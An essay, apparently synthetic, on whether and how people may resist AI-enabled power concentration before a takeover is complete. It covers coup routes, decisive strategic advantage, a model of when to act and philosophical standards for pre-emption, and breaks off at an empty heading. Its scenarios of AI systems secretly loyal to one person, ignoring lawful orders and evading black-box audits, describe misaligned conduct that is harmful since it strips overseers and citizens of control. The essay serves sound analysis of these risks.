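# Resisting AI-enabled power concentration before a takeover is complete

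## What a takeover with AI would be, and what counts as resisting it early

AI-enabled power concentration happens when a small group uses AI to gain power over others that existing checks can no longer limit. These checks include elections, courts, company boards, a free press, strikes, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Nearly all of them work because powerful people need many others to cooperate, and sufficiently advanced AI could end that need. Resistance after that point may be futile, but resisting earlier means acting on a forecast against someone who may have done nothing wrong. Whether early resistance is ever justified, and by what means, is a question for political ethics as much as for AI policy.

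Suppose the head of a country's leading AI project is a few months from power that nobody could check. (The case would be much the same if she were the head of state and controlled the project.) She has broken no law. She won her government contracts through ordinary procurement, replaced most of her staff with AI systems because they were cheaper, and says, perhaps sincerely, that she wants to cure diseases and stay ahead of a rival country. Some of her remaining engineers have concluded that by spring no voter, judge, shareholder or general will be able to make her do anything. They could be wrong about the date or about her. What may they, or anyone else, do this week?

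### What she is approaching

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, starts from Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way over the resistance of others. It defines extreme concentration as having three parts: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These parts don't always occur together. For example, a company can grow enormously powerful while everyone keeps their vote, and a government can strip its citizens of influence but still fall to a general strike ten years later.

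In this report, a takeover is the point at which nobody else can remove or constrain the group. Writers on AI safety often use the word for AI systems that seize control from humans, but here humans seize control, and the AI may do exactly what they ask. A person can fear this without fearing rogue AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, yet in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he calls capture and centralized control of AI the biggest danger. A group can also have great power without having completed a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail, which is fair to ask of the engineers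 too.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others and keep that position. Stead and Hobbs describe the military version, a lead in AI-enabled weapons and intelligence that neutralises adversaries' deterrence and defences. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes two other versions. An actor might have so much more skilled AI labour than anyone else that it could outwit or out-persuade its opponents, or build a secret army. Or it might keep a monopoly on advanced AI and outgrow the rest of the world until it owned nearly everything. No actor is close to that now, since no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Whether anyone could get there is disputed.

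The definition is worldwide, so a ruler who has subdued one country has not completed a takeover in the strict sense if foreign states can still deter her. Her own citizens may nonetheless experience her rule as if the takeover were complete.

### Seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), name three things that would make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

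One way AI could enable a takeover is by giving a single leader a loyal workforce. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours says the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Coups also need people, who may refuse to take part, reveal the plan or change sides. AI systems loyal to a head of state personally, rather than to the law, would do none of this. The leader could at first deploy them openly across the government and the army. If he later cancelled an election, the officials who would have objected would already have lost their jobs.

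Secret loyalties let one person gain control of AI systems without anyone else's consent. In Hadshar's example, a chief executive has his company's current AI systems build a hidden allegiance to him into the next generation, which passes it on to the generation after. The company is far ahead of its competitors, so ministries and armed forces buy its systems. Later he uses that allegiance to take power. He might only need to have the systems ignore certain orders, without staging an armed coup. Inspection may not help much, because if one supplier has a big enough lead, only its own systems are capable enough to do the inspecting.

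The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as strategic planning, weapons design or offensive hacking. A group that has these while its opponents do not can use them before anyone has built a defence. Hacking would be especially tempting against an automated military because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a successful attacker could take control of its forces as well as disable them.

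One objection is that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar replies that slow procurement is itself a worry, because an institution with no habit of careful vetting may suddenly hurry when a rival does. She also argues that a plotter does not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country because everyone else believed they had already won. The second reply is stronger because it rests on actual coups. But 80,000 Hours concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups, so it is unclear how far those precedents apply to a country like the United States.

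*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past a government that can see it growing and has the means to stop it. These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the difference between 23 percent and 10 or 40 percent shouldn't be given much weight. The reason for ranking governments above companies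 is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the numbers.

### Getting there without a coup

Hadshar thinks a focus on seizures misses a good deal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described how power could become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and can strike. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, that reason would weaken or vanish. She compared this with the resource curse, the tendency of some states that live off oil or diamonds to exploit their people. By her rough figures, oil supplies 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong enough before the oil money arrived, which would be good news for other established democracies. Or perhaps 30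 percent is not that much. A handful of oil states is too few to show which explanation is right, and Hadshar does not claim otherwise.

Hadshar also worries that people would be unable to see this kind of dependence happening and organise against it, which would make it more damaging. Events may move so fast that journalists, judges and legislators have to rely on AI systems to follow them, and those systems may favour whoever built them. She grants that AI could also make facts much easier to check, but she is concerned about the powerful having better tools than everyone else.

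In the world Hadshar imagines, elections continue. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased systems, the candidates compete over handouts, voters are fairly content, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Her interviewer objected that pensioners and the unemployed still have the vote, whatever they contribute to the economy. Hadshar agreed that values, as well as economic leverage, protect people, but said that most of humanity lives outside democracies and that values may shift quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Her points show only that values could fail to protect people.

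*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without oligarchs or any coordinated bid for power. Companies and states replace people with machines because machines are more competitive, and those that hold out lose to those that don't. People trying to resist would have to slow down a process that possibly has no culprit, whereas in Hadshar's version a small group does end up in charge.

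### Four stages, and what an observer could see

The progression from an ordinary lead to a takeover has no sharp boundaries, but splitting it into four stages is useful because the evidence at each is so different. A fictional story by 80,000 Hours about a company called Apex AI illustrates most of these stages.

1. Ordinary lead. The group has better AI than its rivals and still loses court cases, contracts and votes. Outsiders see strong products, large data centres and rising revenue, which is also what they would see of any successful company. Apex starts here in 2029, when its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists and competitors are months behind.

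2. Growing independence from checks. The group still obeys, but it needs other people less and less. An observer might notice that it keeps its best models to itself, that human staff around the leader are disappearing, that auditors cannot get in, or that military systems have orders to follow a named person. Apex secures three of the nine seats on the council that oversees American AI development and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the country's AI computing power under one roof, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal dies.

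3. Attempted seizure. The group moves against a check directly: it defies a ruling, cancels an election or turns armed force on the legislature. The evidence is now about as good as it will get, and there may be very little time to use it. If the plot runs on secret loyalties, outsiders may see only that some orders do not get carried out.

4. Completed takeover. Opponents can try to remove the group, and they will fail. Newspapers may still appear and people may still vote, so the surface can look much as it did before. The proof lies in what would happen if somebody tried, and nobody can observe that without trying.

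By 2035 the executives in the story could take over the council by force, but they skip the attempted seizure because their systems already steer every major decision. Anyone who was waiting for a coup before acting has waited too long, and never had a clear crime to point to. The project leader in the opening example is likewise in the stage of growing independence, where each thing an observer can see has an innocent explanation.

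Some of this already exists. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, write that public authority increasingly operates through privately built systems. Since January 2026 the US defence department has aimed to build an "AI-first" force, and it accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. TVW reports that the government's screening of new frontier models before release is voluntary. Secret loyalties exist in research models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors without access to a model's internals rarely found them, although monitoring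 the training data detected them reliably. In October, OpenAI's chief executive told his staff that one possible outcome was a single dominant AI company, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He called that outcome "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Armies that need no soldiers, economies that need no workers and AI that improves itself without human help remain forecasts, though Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever, but AI has advanced since then.

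### What counts as resistance

Early resistance is action to stop, slow or constrain such an actor before a takeover is complete. This includes both voting and bombing, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the other. Here are the main forms, ordered roughly by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to undo.

- Lawful opposition includes votes, lawsuits, regulation and permitted protest. If the fear turns out to be baseless, a later parliament can repeal the law.
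- Disclosure means telling a regulator, a court or the public what the project is doing. It may be legal, or it may break a contract or a secrecy law.
- Refusal to work runs from one resignation to a general strike, and includes the soldier who declines an order. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, combined refusal with a public warning.
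- Civil disobedience is open, non-violent law-breaking, such as blocking the gates of a data centre. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a study of how people, states, companies and AI check one another, lists it among the people's checks on the state, beside voting and protest.
- Sabotage damages or disables equipment, software or buildings, usually in secret. The harm can spread to people who depend on the same systems and have no part in the quarrel.
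- Armed force injures and kills, and nobody can reverse that.

Governments can use most of these as well, against a company at home or against another state's project.

The order describes typical cases, and less harmful actions are not always easier to reverse. Nobody can take back a disclosure, and publishing the workings of a dangerous model might do far more damage than cutting a cable. A lawful ban on a useful technology could harm a country more than blocking gates for a week.

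Still, the engineers' question has a different answer for each form of resistance. They can resign tomorrow on a hunch, because their employer has no right to their labour. To leak her plans, they need a reason that outweighs the promises they made. To wreck her servers, they need to be confident about what she will do with them and have grounds for thinking that a regulator or a court could not stop her instead. To shoot her, they would have to show that a woman who has broken no law has lost her right not to be killed. Someone could consistently hold that they ought to resign, may leak her plans, and must not wreck the servers or shoot her. Timing complicates these judgements, because the evidence against her may improve only as she moves towards openly seizing power, and over the same months a resignation or a strike hinders her less and less.

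## Why waiting can make resistance impossible

If the engineers wait until the project leader's intentions are clear, they may be unable to stop her. In a few months she may defy a court or lock out the auditors, which would show them what she intends. They would lose little by waiting if they could stop her just as easily then, but by that point she may no longer need the people whose refusal would once have stopped her. This worry rests on an old claim about how rulers stay in power.

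### What rulers need from other people

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that one man can rule millions only because his subjects lend him their eyes, hands and soldiers. A few favourites serve the tyrant, hundreds serve the favourites and thousands serve the hundreds, all hoping to gain by it. If they stopped, he would fall without anyone striking a blow. David Hume argued similarly in 1741 that governors depend on opinion because the governed always outnumber them. He thought this was true even of despots, since a sultan could drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers depend on other people for labour, skills, information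 and armed force, and he catalogued nearly two hundred methods of nonviolent resistance, many of them ways of withholding these things.

Rulers have rarely needed everybody. An army recruited from one ethnic group may fire on another, and a state funded by oil can ignore people who don't work in the oilfields. How much a person can restrain a ruler seems to depend on how hard it would be for the ruler to do without that person. AI could make nearly everyone easier to do without.

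Soldiers can refuse to fire, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a country could lose this check without anyone plotting a coup. In its scenario, tension with a rival is rising, so military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which the robots should obey when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

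Officials can resist an order by delaying it, asking for it in writing, leaking it or resigning. In another of the scenarios from Forethought, a popular president has AI systems across the executive branch put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but he still replaces human staff with machines. Resignation usually deprives a government of help, but here it removes people the president would otherwise have to dismiss.

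A strike hurts only as long as the strikers cannot be replaced. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run, and could cost less than $1 once factories make robots in large numbers. Robots must improve a good deal before they match humans at all physical tasks, so a strike by electricians or lorry drivers would hurt for some time yet. But a ruler who had robots that capable could withstand a general strike and later dismiss the supporters who put him in power, so La Boétie's favourites would lose their hold on the tyrant along with everybody else.

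The project leader's engineers may lose their leverage before any of these groups, because AI can do their work without a robot body. Forethought imagines an AI project that replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The system would then follow legal instructions that a decent engineer would have refused, and it wouldn't alert a journalist. Because groups lose leverage at different times, there is no single date on which resistance becomes impossible. The first people to lose it may also be the ones who know most about the project.

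Developers could train military and government systems to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought expects them to face considerable pressure to do so. A machine that reliably refused such orders might even be a better check on power than a frightened conscript. The danger arises when the person whose power needs checking also controls which orders the machines obey.

### When acting early beats waiting

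A simple model shows how much a closing window matters. Suppose someone must choose between resisting now and waiting until the actor's intentions are clear. Let

- p be the chance that the actor will attempt a takeover;
- L be the loss if the takeover succeeds;
- c be the cost of resisting;
- s0 be the chance that resistance works now;
- s1 be the chance that it works later, when everyone knows what the actor intends.

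Someone who resists now pays c whatever the actor was planning. If the actor was planning a takeover, it still succeeds with probability 1 − s0. The expected cost of acting now is therefore

c + p(1 − s0)L.

Someone who waits pays nothing if the actor turns out to be harmless. If the actor does attempt a takeover, the person who waited pays c at that point and loses L with probability 1 − s1. The expected cost of waiting is

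p[c + (1 − s1)L].

Acting now is better only if it costs less. Subtracting pc and p(1 − s0)L from both sides leaves

(1 − p)c < pL(s0 − s1).

The left side is the expected loss from resisting someone who would never have attempted a takeover. The right side is the expected loss that early resistance would prevent but late resistance would not. If waiting does not lower the chance of success, so that s1 is as high as s0, the right side is zero and acting early is never worth it, however terrible the takeover would be.

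Suppose the probability of a takeover attempt is p = 0.2, a successful takeover causes a loss of L = 100, acting now causes a loss of c = 10, and resistance that starts now has a probability s0 = 0.6 of stopping an attempt. The expected loss from acting now is then 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 18. The expected loss from waiting depends on s1, the probability that resistance stops an attempt if it starts later. The probability of an attempt above which acting now is better than waiting also depends on s1.

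| Chance that later resistance works (s1) | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Acting now wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 18 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 18 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 17% |

If the engineers would have a one-in-two chance of stopping the leader after she revealed her plans, they should wait unless they think she is more likely than not to try to seize power. If they would have only a one-in-ten chance, believing there is a one-in-five chance that she will try is enough to justify acting before she does.

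The inequality compares two ways of resisting, so each must also be compared with never resisting. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL, which is 20 here. Acting now is better than that only if c is less than p × s0 × L, or 12. If c rose to 13, acting now would have a total expected loss of 21, and doing nothing would be better even if resistance were about to become impossible. Someone using only the inequality would act in that case.

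*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a similar threshold for states. In its model, a threatened state can fight now and suffer a guaranteed loss, or hold back and risk losing its sovereignty if its rival turns aggressive. It fights if the probability that the rival turns aggressive exceeds the loss from fighting divided by the value of its sovereignty. This threshold covers the case in which early resistance always works and later resistance never does. If fighting means a loss of 10 and sovereignty is worth 100, the state fights at any probability above 10 percent.

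Among other simplifications, the model assumes that waiting brings certainty, but someone using secretly loyal AI systems might give no sign until the takeover was complete. If later resistance would work half the time, but resisters had only a one-in-four chance of noticing the attempt soon enough to resist, the expected loss from waiting would be 18, the same as from acting now. Later evidence can also be misleading, so people who wait may still resist an innocent person.

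In the model, p is also a fact about the actor that resistance cannot change. But a leader who meets resistance might give up her plans, or she might bring them forward because she now has enemies. The single number c does not show who bears it, and it leaves out the possibility that resistance escalates. Anyone who already dislikes the leader will also find it easy to exaggerate p from 10 percent to 30.

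Perhaps the most important omission is that people can act early to keep later resistance possible. Suppose a modest measure, such as a rule that human soldiers guard the data centres, has a cost of 1 and raises s1 from 0.1 to 0.5. Adopting the measure and then waiting has a total cost of 13, compared with 18 for acting now and 20 for waiting without it. The measure is a mild form of early resistance, since it constrains the leader before she has done anything wrong, but it requires much less confidence about her intentions than a serious attack on her project would.

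### Could a lead become decisive?

The numbers matter most where s1 is low, so it is important whether s1 would fall that far. Replacing people at home would lower it, but foreign governments would still have armies, and some have nuclear weapons. The leader would need a decisive strategic advantage to remove that check as well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the most influential arguments that such an advantage is coming in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that once AI can do AI research, it will soon lead to superintelligence, equivalent to billions of automated scientists working day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead fought the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Iraq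 lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 lives, while the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 lives. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress were very fast.

An advantage must also last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect this to happen. In their view, automated research makes the leader's advantage in AI grow by itself, and the leader uses that advantage to build weapons that can neutralise rivals cheaply. It then uses force, or the threat of force, to shut down every other AI programme, so nobody is left to catch up. The advantage lasts only if every step works, and the paper adds that a state could win the race and then fail to hold itself together.

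The Gulf War is weaker evidence than its casualty figures make it seem. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but did not try to govern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the later war in Iraq and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan as American failures to impose a political outcome on a much weaker country. But the United States fought those wars with human soldiers and needed the support of voters, who could tire of the fighting. A ruler with a machine army and no need for votes would have neither problem, so these failures may be less relevant to such a ruler than they seem.

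### Surviving nuclear retaliation

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A state that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with its own nuclear weapons is much harder to dominate. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman write that any decisive military advantage would require defeating that ability. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, considers the technical conditions for a decisive strategic advantage so demanding that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to produce one.

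An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained the difficulties in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Submarines make it very hard to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but defenders can jam the sensors or confuse them with recordings of submarines. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal for the attacker. Defenders can protect missile launchers on lorries by building decoys, covering roads with netting or driving faster, though these launchers seem easier to find than submarines because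 AI is good at picking vehicles out of satellite images. Defenders don't need AI as good as the attacker's for any of these measures.

Missile defence is difficult because a rival can add cheap decoys faster than anyone can add interceptors. Aschenbrenner points to the interception of "99%" of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel, but Winter-Levy warns against drawing lessons for a continent from the defence of small areas of a small country. He says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. That would change the economics, but rivals would see the factories being built and could start looking for other ways to deliver a bomb.

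Communications are the most uncertain part. In a 2025 Lawfare article, Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy also considers cyberattack the most plausible route for AI. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines may carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

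An attacker would have to get all of this right without a rehearsal. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country on a claim that nobody could test. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

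Experts disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. Most academics who write on deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make a nuclear threat more credible long before it made an attack safe. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. A leader can gain a lot from a threat she never carries out, so the academics' argument casts more doubt on a safe first strike than on coercion.

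### Slow machines and fast followers

Physical deployment is slow, which gives rivals time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think armies would need to test new systems, rewrite their plans and train people even after a sudden breakthrough. But defenders also need time to build new equipment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American submarine. Construction began in 2020, the first boat is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI found a way in 2035 to track these submarines, the navy could not design a replacement by 2036. Decoys and netting are quicker, so much depends on whether cheap countermeasures are enough.

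Winter-Levy argues that if AI produces military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, those states would be vulnerable for a time. Something like this may have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, although never good enough for a disarming strike. Rivals would see a sensor network being built across an ocean, but they would have no visible warning if a state got better at analyzing data it already collects, so the most dangerous period could be one that other states don't notice.

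Fear of such a period could also make things worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states that are losing ground might find automated nuclear launch decisions attractive. Automation could preserve their ability to retaliate but increase the risk of accidental war.

It is also unclear whether anyone would get far enough ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the argument that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it. Followers can also learn from the leader's models or steal them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal what it needed to match them. His forecast of a decisive lead therefore depends on better security than he said those laboratories had.

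Copying or stealing the leader's model helps a rival less if the leader's automated researchers can build a far better one within a month. Mateusz points out that nobody knows under what conditions AI would improve itself in this way, or where the process would stop. The disagreement about whether rivals can catch up is therefore mostly about self-improvement. Past cases of followers copying leaders can't settle it, because human researchers did most of the work on both sides.

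The 2026 figures from Stead and Hobbs on chips and computing capacity suggest a large American lead in hardware. A rival could therefore steal a model and still lack the chips to run millions of copies. But who owns the chips is only indirect evidence of how many months a follower would need to match the leader's best model, or of whether that gap would widen once AI did most of the research. Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that a small American lead might compound into a much larger one, but they considered it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage was possible. They also noted that other countries might expect any such advantage to be temporary, which would give them less reason to take desperate measures against it.

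Nuclear deterrence may help other nuclear powers but hurt the leader's own citizens. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they cannot make its government do much that it doesn't want to do. A ruler with nuclear weapons and a machine army would have the same protection, so foreign governments could not safely rescue her citizens. For those citizens, s1 depends mainly on how many soldiers, officials and workers she still needs. It could fall close to zero even if no state ever gains a decisive strategic advantage.

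## How near a threat must be before resistance is allowed

If citizens can lose their power over their leader before she openly does anything wrong, a rule that makes them wait for proof may protect nobody. The English philosopher John Locke objected to such rules in section 220 of his *Second Treatise* (1689). He wrote that telling people they may replace their government once a tyrant has destroyed it amounts to telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty when the chains are on. He argued that people are never safe from tyranny if they cannot escape it until they are completely under it, so they have a right to prevent it as well as to get out of it.

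Most writers on revolution, war and self-defence accept some form of pre-emption, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. They disagree much more about prevention, which is force against a more distant danger that may never arrive.

### Locke, Hobbes and Kant

Locke thought resistance required more than suspicion. He wrote that people will put up with bad laws and serious mistakes, and resist only when a long train of abuses makes the ruler's design visible. He imagined a passenger whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, then notorious for its slave market. Headwinds, leaks and shortages sometimes force the ship off course, but the captain always turns back. Although no single turn proves the captain's intent, the passenger would be foolish to wait until he saw the harbour.

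Locke's train must consist of abuses, though, and his examples are breaches of trust, such as a prince bribing representatives or fixing elections in advance. The project leader has done nothing like this. Her engineers are more like passengers who notice that soon only the captain will be able to steer. That should worry them, but they can't infer from it where she is taking the ship.

Locke also explained why some threats justify force sooner than others. A traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, even if it holds less than twelve pence, but he may not hurt a man who refuses to return £100 left in his care, although that man does him far more financial damage. The highwayman leaves no time to go to court, and no court could restore the traveller's life, whereas a court can recover the £100. Locke therefore asks whether the loss is irreparable and whether the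 law can still help. A completed takeover would be about as irreparable as a loss can be. But as long as a judge can still stop the project leader, her case is closer to that of the man who keeps the £100, against whom Locke does not allow force.

Tunick (2014), in *John Locke and the right to bear arms*, reads section 220 as largely about preparation. The people must decide together how to deal with a possible tyrant, well before one appears. While courts and elections work, someone who believes the government has become a tyranny should use them first, because he could be mistaken. On this reading, Locke supports an early law about who commands robot soldiers more than he supports an early attack on someone who might one day command them.

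The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* points out a gap in Locke's account. He assumed, without much argument, that people would not revolt until most of them had suffered badly. That assumption made his doctrine look safe, but it also ties resistance to suffering that people can feel. Contented voters who have lost their influence to a few oligarchs might never feel it. (Whether a majority must agree before anyone resists is a question about standing, which comes later.)

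Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), would have given the engineers almost no room to act. Writing just after the English Civil War, he argued that subjects make their covenant with one another, not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break it. If one subject claims that the sovereign has broken it and another disagrees, no judge can decide between them, and they can only settle the matter by force. Hobbes thought the worst that any government does to its people was hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. His one exception was that a subject may resist when the sovereign's men come to kill him, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life.

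Hobbes also argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour, and no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor. A ruler with an AI workforce and a machine army would not depend on her subjects in this way. One of Hobbes's reasons for trusting absolute rulers therefore fails in her case, although his fear of civil war applies as much as ever.

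Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), called the ban on rebellion absolute, even when the head of state has become a tyrant. Like Hobbes, he asked who would decide. If the people could judge the head of state, there would have to be another head above him to settle their dispute, and the same problem would arise again. Kant quotes the jurist Gottfried Achenwall, who held that people may take up arms when the danger from enduring injustice exceeds the danger from resisting it. Kant rejects this test, which is close to the comparison in the timing model. He thought it confuses what makes people happy with what is right and encourages us to judge revolts by their results. Had the Swiss, Dutch and British revolutions failed, he wrote, readers would think their celebrated founders had deserved execution.

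Kant left citizens "freedom of the pen", the right to say publicly that the ruler is acting unjustly. Two scholars warn against reading him as a defender of blind obedience. Guyer (2012) argues that Kant divided authority within the state and gave a people represented by a parliament genuine rights against the executive. Maliks (2012) argues that Kant never believed in an unconditional duty to obey.

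Philosophers have answered Kant in two main ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allen Buchanan argues that when a government is terrible enough, using minimal force without authority can be the lesser evil, provided it is likely to secure basic justice. Christopher Finlay argues that if everyone has a duty to help make rights secure, and the government makes that impossible, the duty counts in favour of revolution. Both replies are persuasive when a government is already monstrous, but they give much weaker support for using force against a person who has not yet done anything monstrous.

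Kant was far more permissive about states. He wrote in *The Science of Right* (1797) that as long as states have no common judge, one may attack another that is arming against it, or even one whose power has merely grown to a frightening degree. He thought states had a duty to leave this lawless condition. Strangely, until they did, his view would let a foreign government bomb the project leader's country because her project had made it too strong, but would let her engineers do no more than publish their objections.

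How early resistance is allowed also depends heavily on whether the person using AI to concentrate power runs a company or the country. Hobbes and Kant protect the sovereign from resistance, but a chief executive isn't a sovereign. Hobbes also expressly lets the sovereign act in advance to prevent discord. On either philosopher's view, a parliament could therefore stop a company head early, whereas citizens could hardly resist a head of state who did the same things.

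### The *Caroline* and immediate necessity

The best-known strict standard comes from a small British raid in 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada were using an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to carry supplies from the United States. British forces burned the ship, killed two men and sent the wreck over Niagara Falls, according to Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020). Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841, and repeated in 1842, that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

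*The Law of the Day* finds that Webster's letter requires necessity, proportionality and imminence, meaning that the attack is about to happen. It adds that earlier standards for defensive war, including Kant's, were often much looser. A strict test is attractive because when the enemy is about to fire, there is little doubt about what he intends, and prolonged negotiation is no longer a reasonable alternative.

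It is doubtful whether the British raid itself met Webster's requirements. *The Merits of the Case* reports that people at the time disagreed, often along national lines, and that one later historian thought the raid hardly met them. Robert Phillimore, a British defender of the raid, argued in 1842 that the rebels had been firing on the frontier day and night, and that the steamer was supplying them with food and weapons. If he was right, an attack was already under way. The case that produced the formula is therefore a poor example of acting against a distant danger.

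The formula has also been flexible in practice. Opinio Juris notes that lawyers have cited it both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway in the Second World War and to justify broad claims in the War on Terror. The 1945 UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so some international lawyers conclude that even pre-emption is now illegal.

Criminal law has a somewhat looser standard. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, permits force that a person believes is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force "on the present occasion". This allows force against an attack that is not yet imminent, as long as the force itself is needed immediately. The drafters gave the example of an assailant who leaves to fetch reinforcements. The victim may stop him from going, because the victim could not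 fight off the whole group when they returned.

Paul Robinson, an American criminal lawyer, gives a harder example, in which a kidnapper announces that he will kill his captive in a week and brings him food every morning. If the law required the killing to be imminent, the captive would have to wait until the kidnapper stood over him with a knife. It seems absurd to forbid the captive to strike on the second morning if that is his best chance. Courts that insist on imminence have reached harsher results. In 1989 the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Judy Norman, who had shot her sleeping husband after some twenty years of severe abuse, because he was not about to kill her at that moment.

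However, the captive's kidnapper had said what he would do and had already committed a serious crime, and Norman's husband had beaten her for years. The engineers have no comparable evidence. The Code would not help them in any case, since a takeover next spring is hardly force "on the present occasion".

### Sufficient threats and last windows

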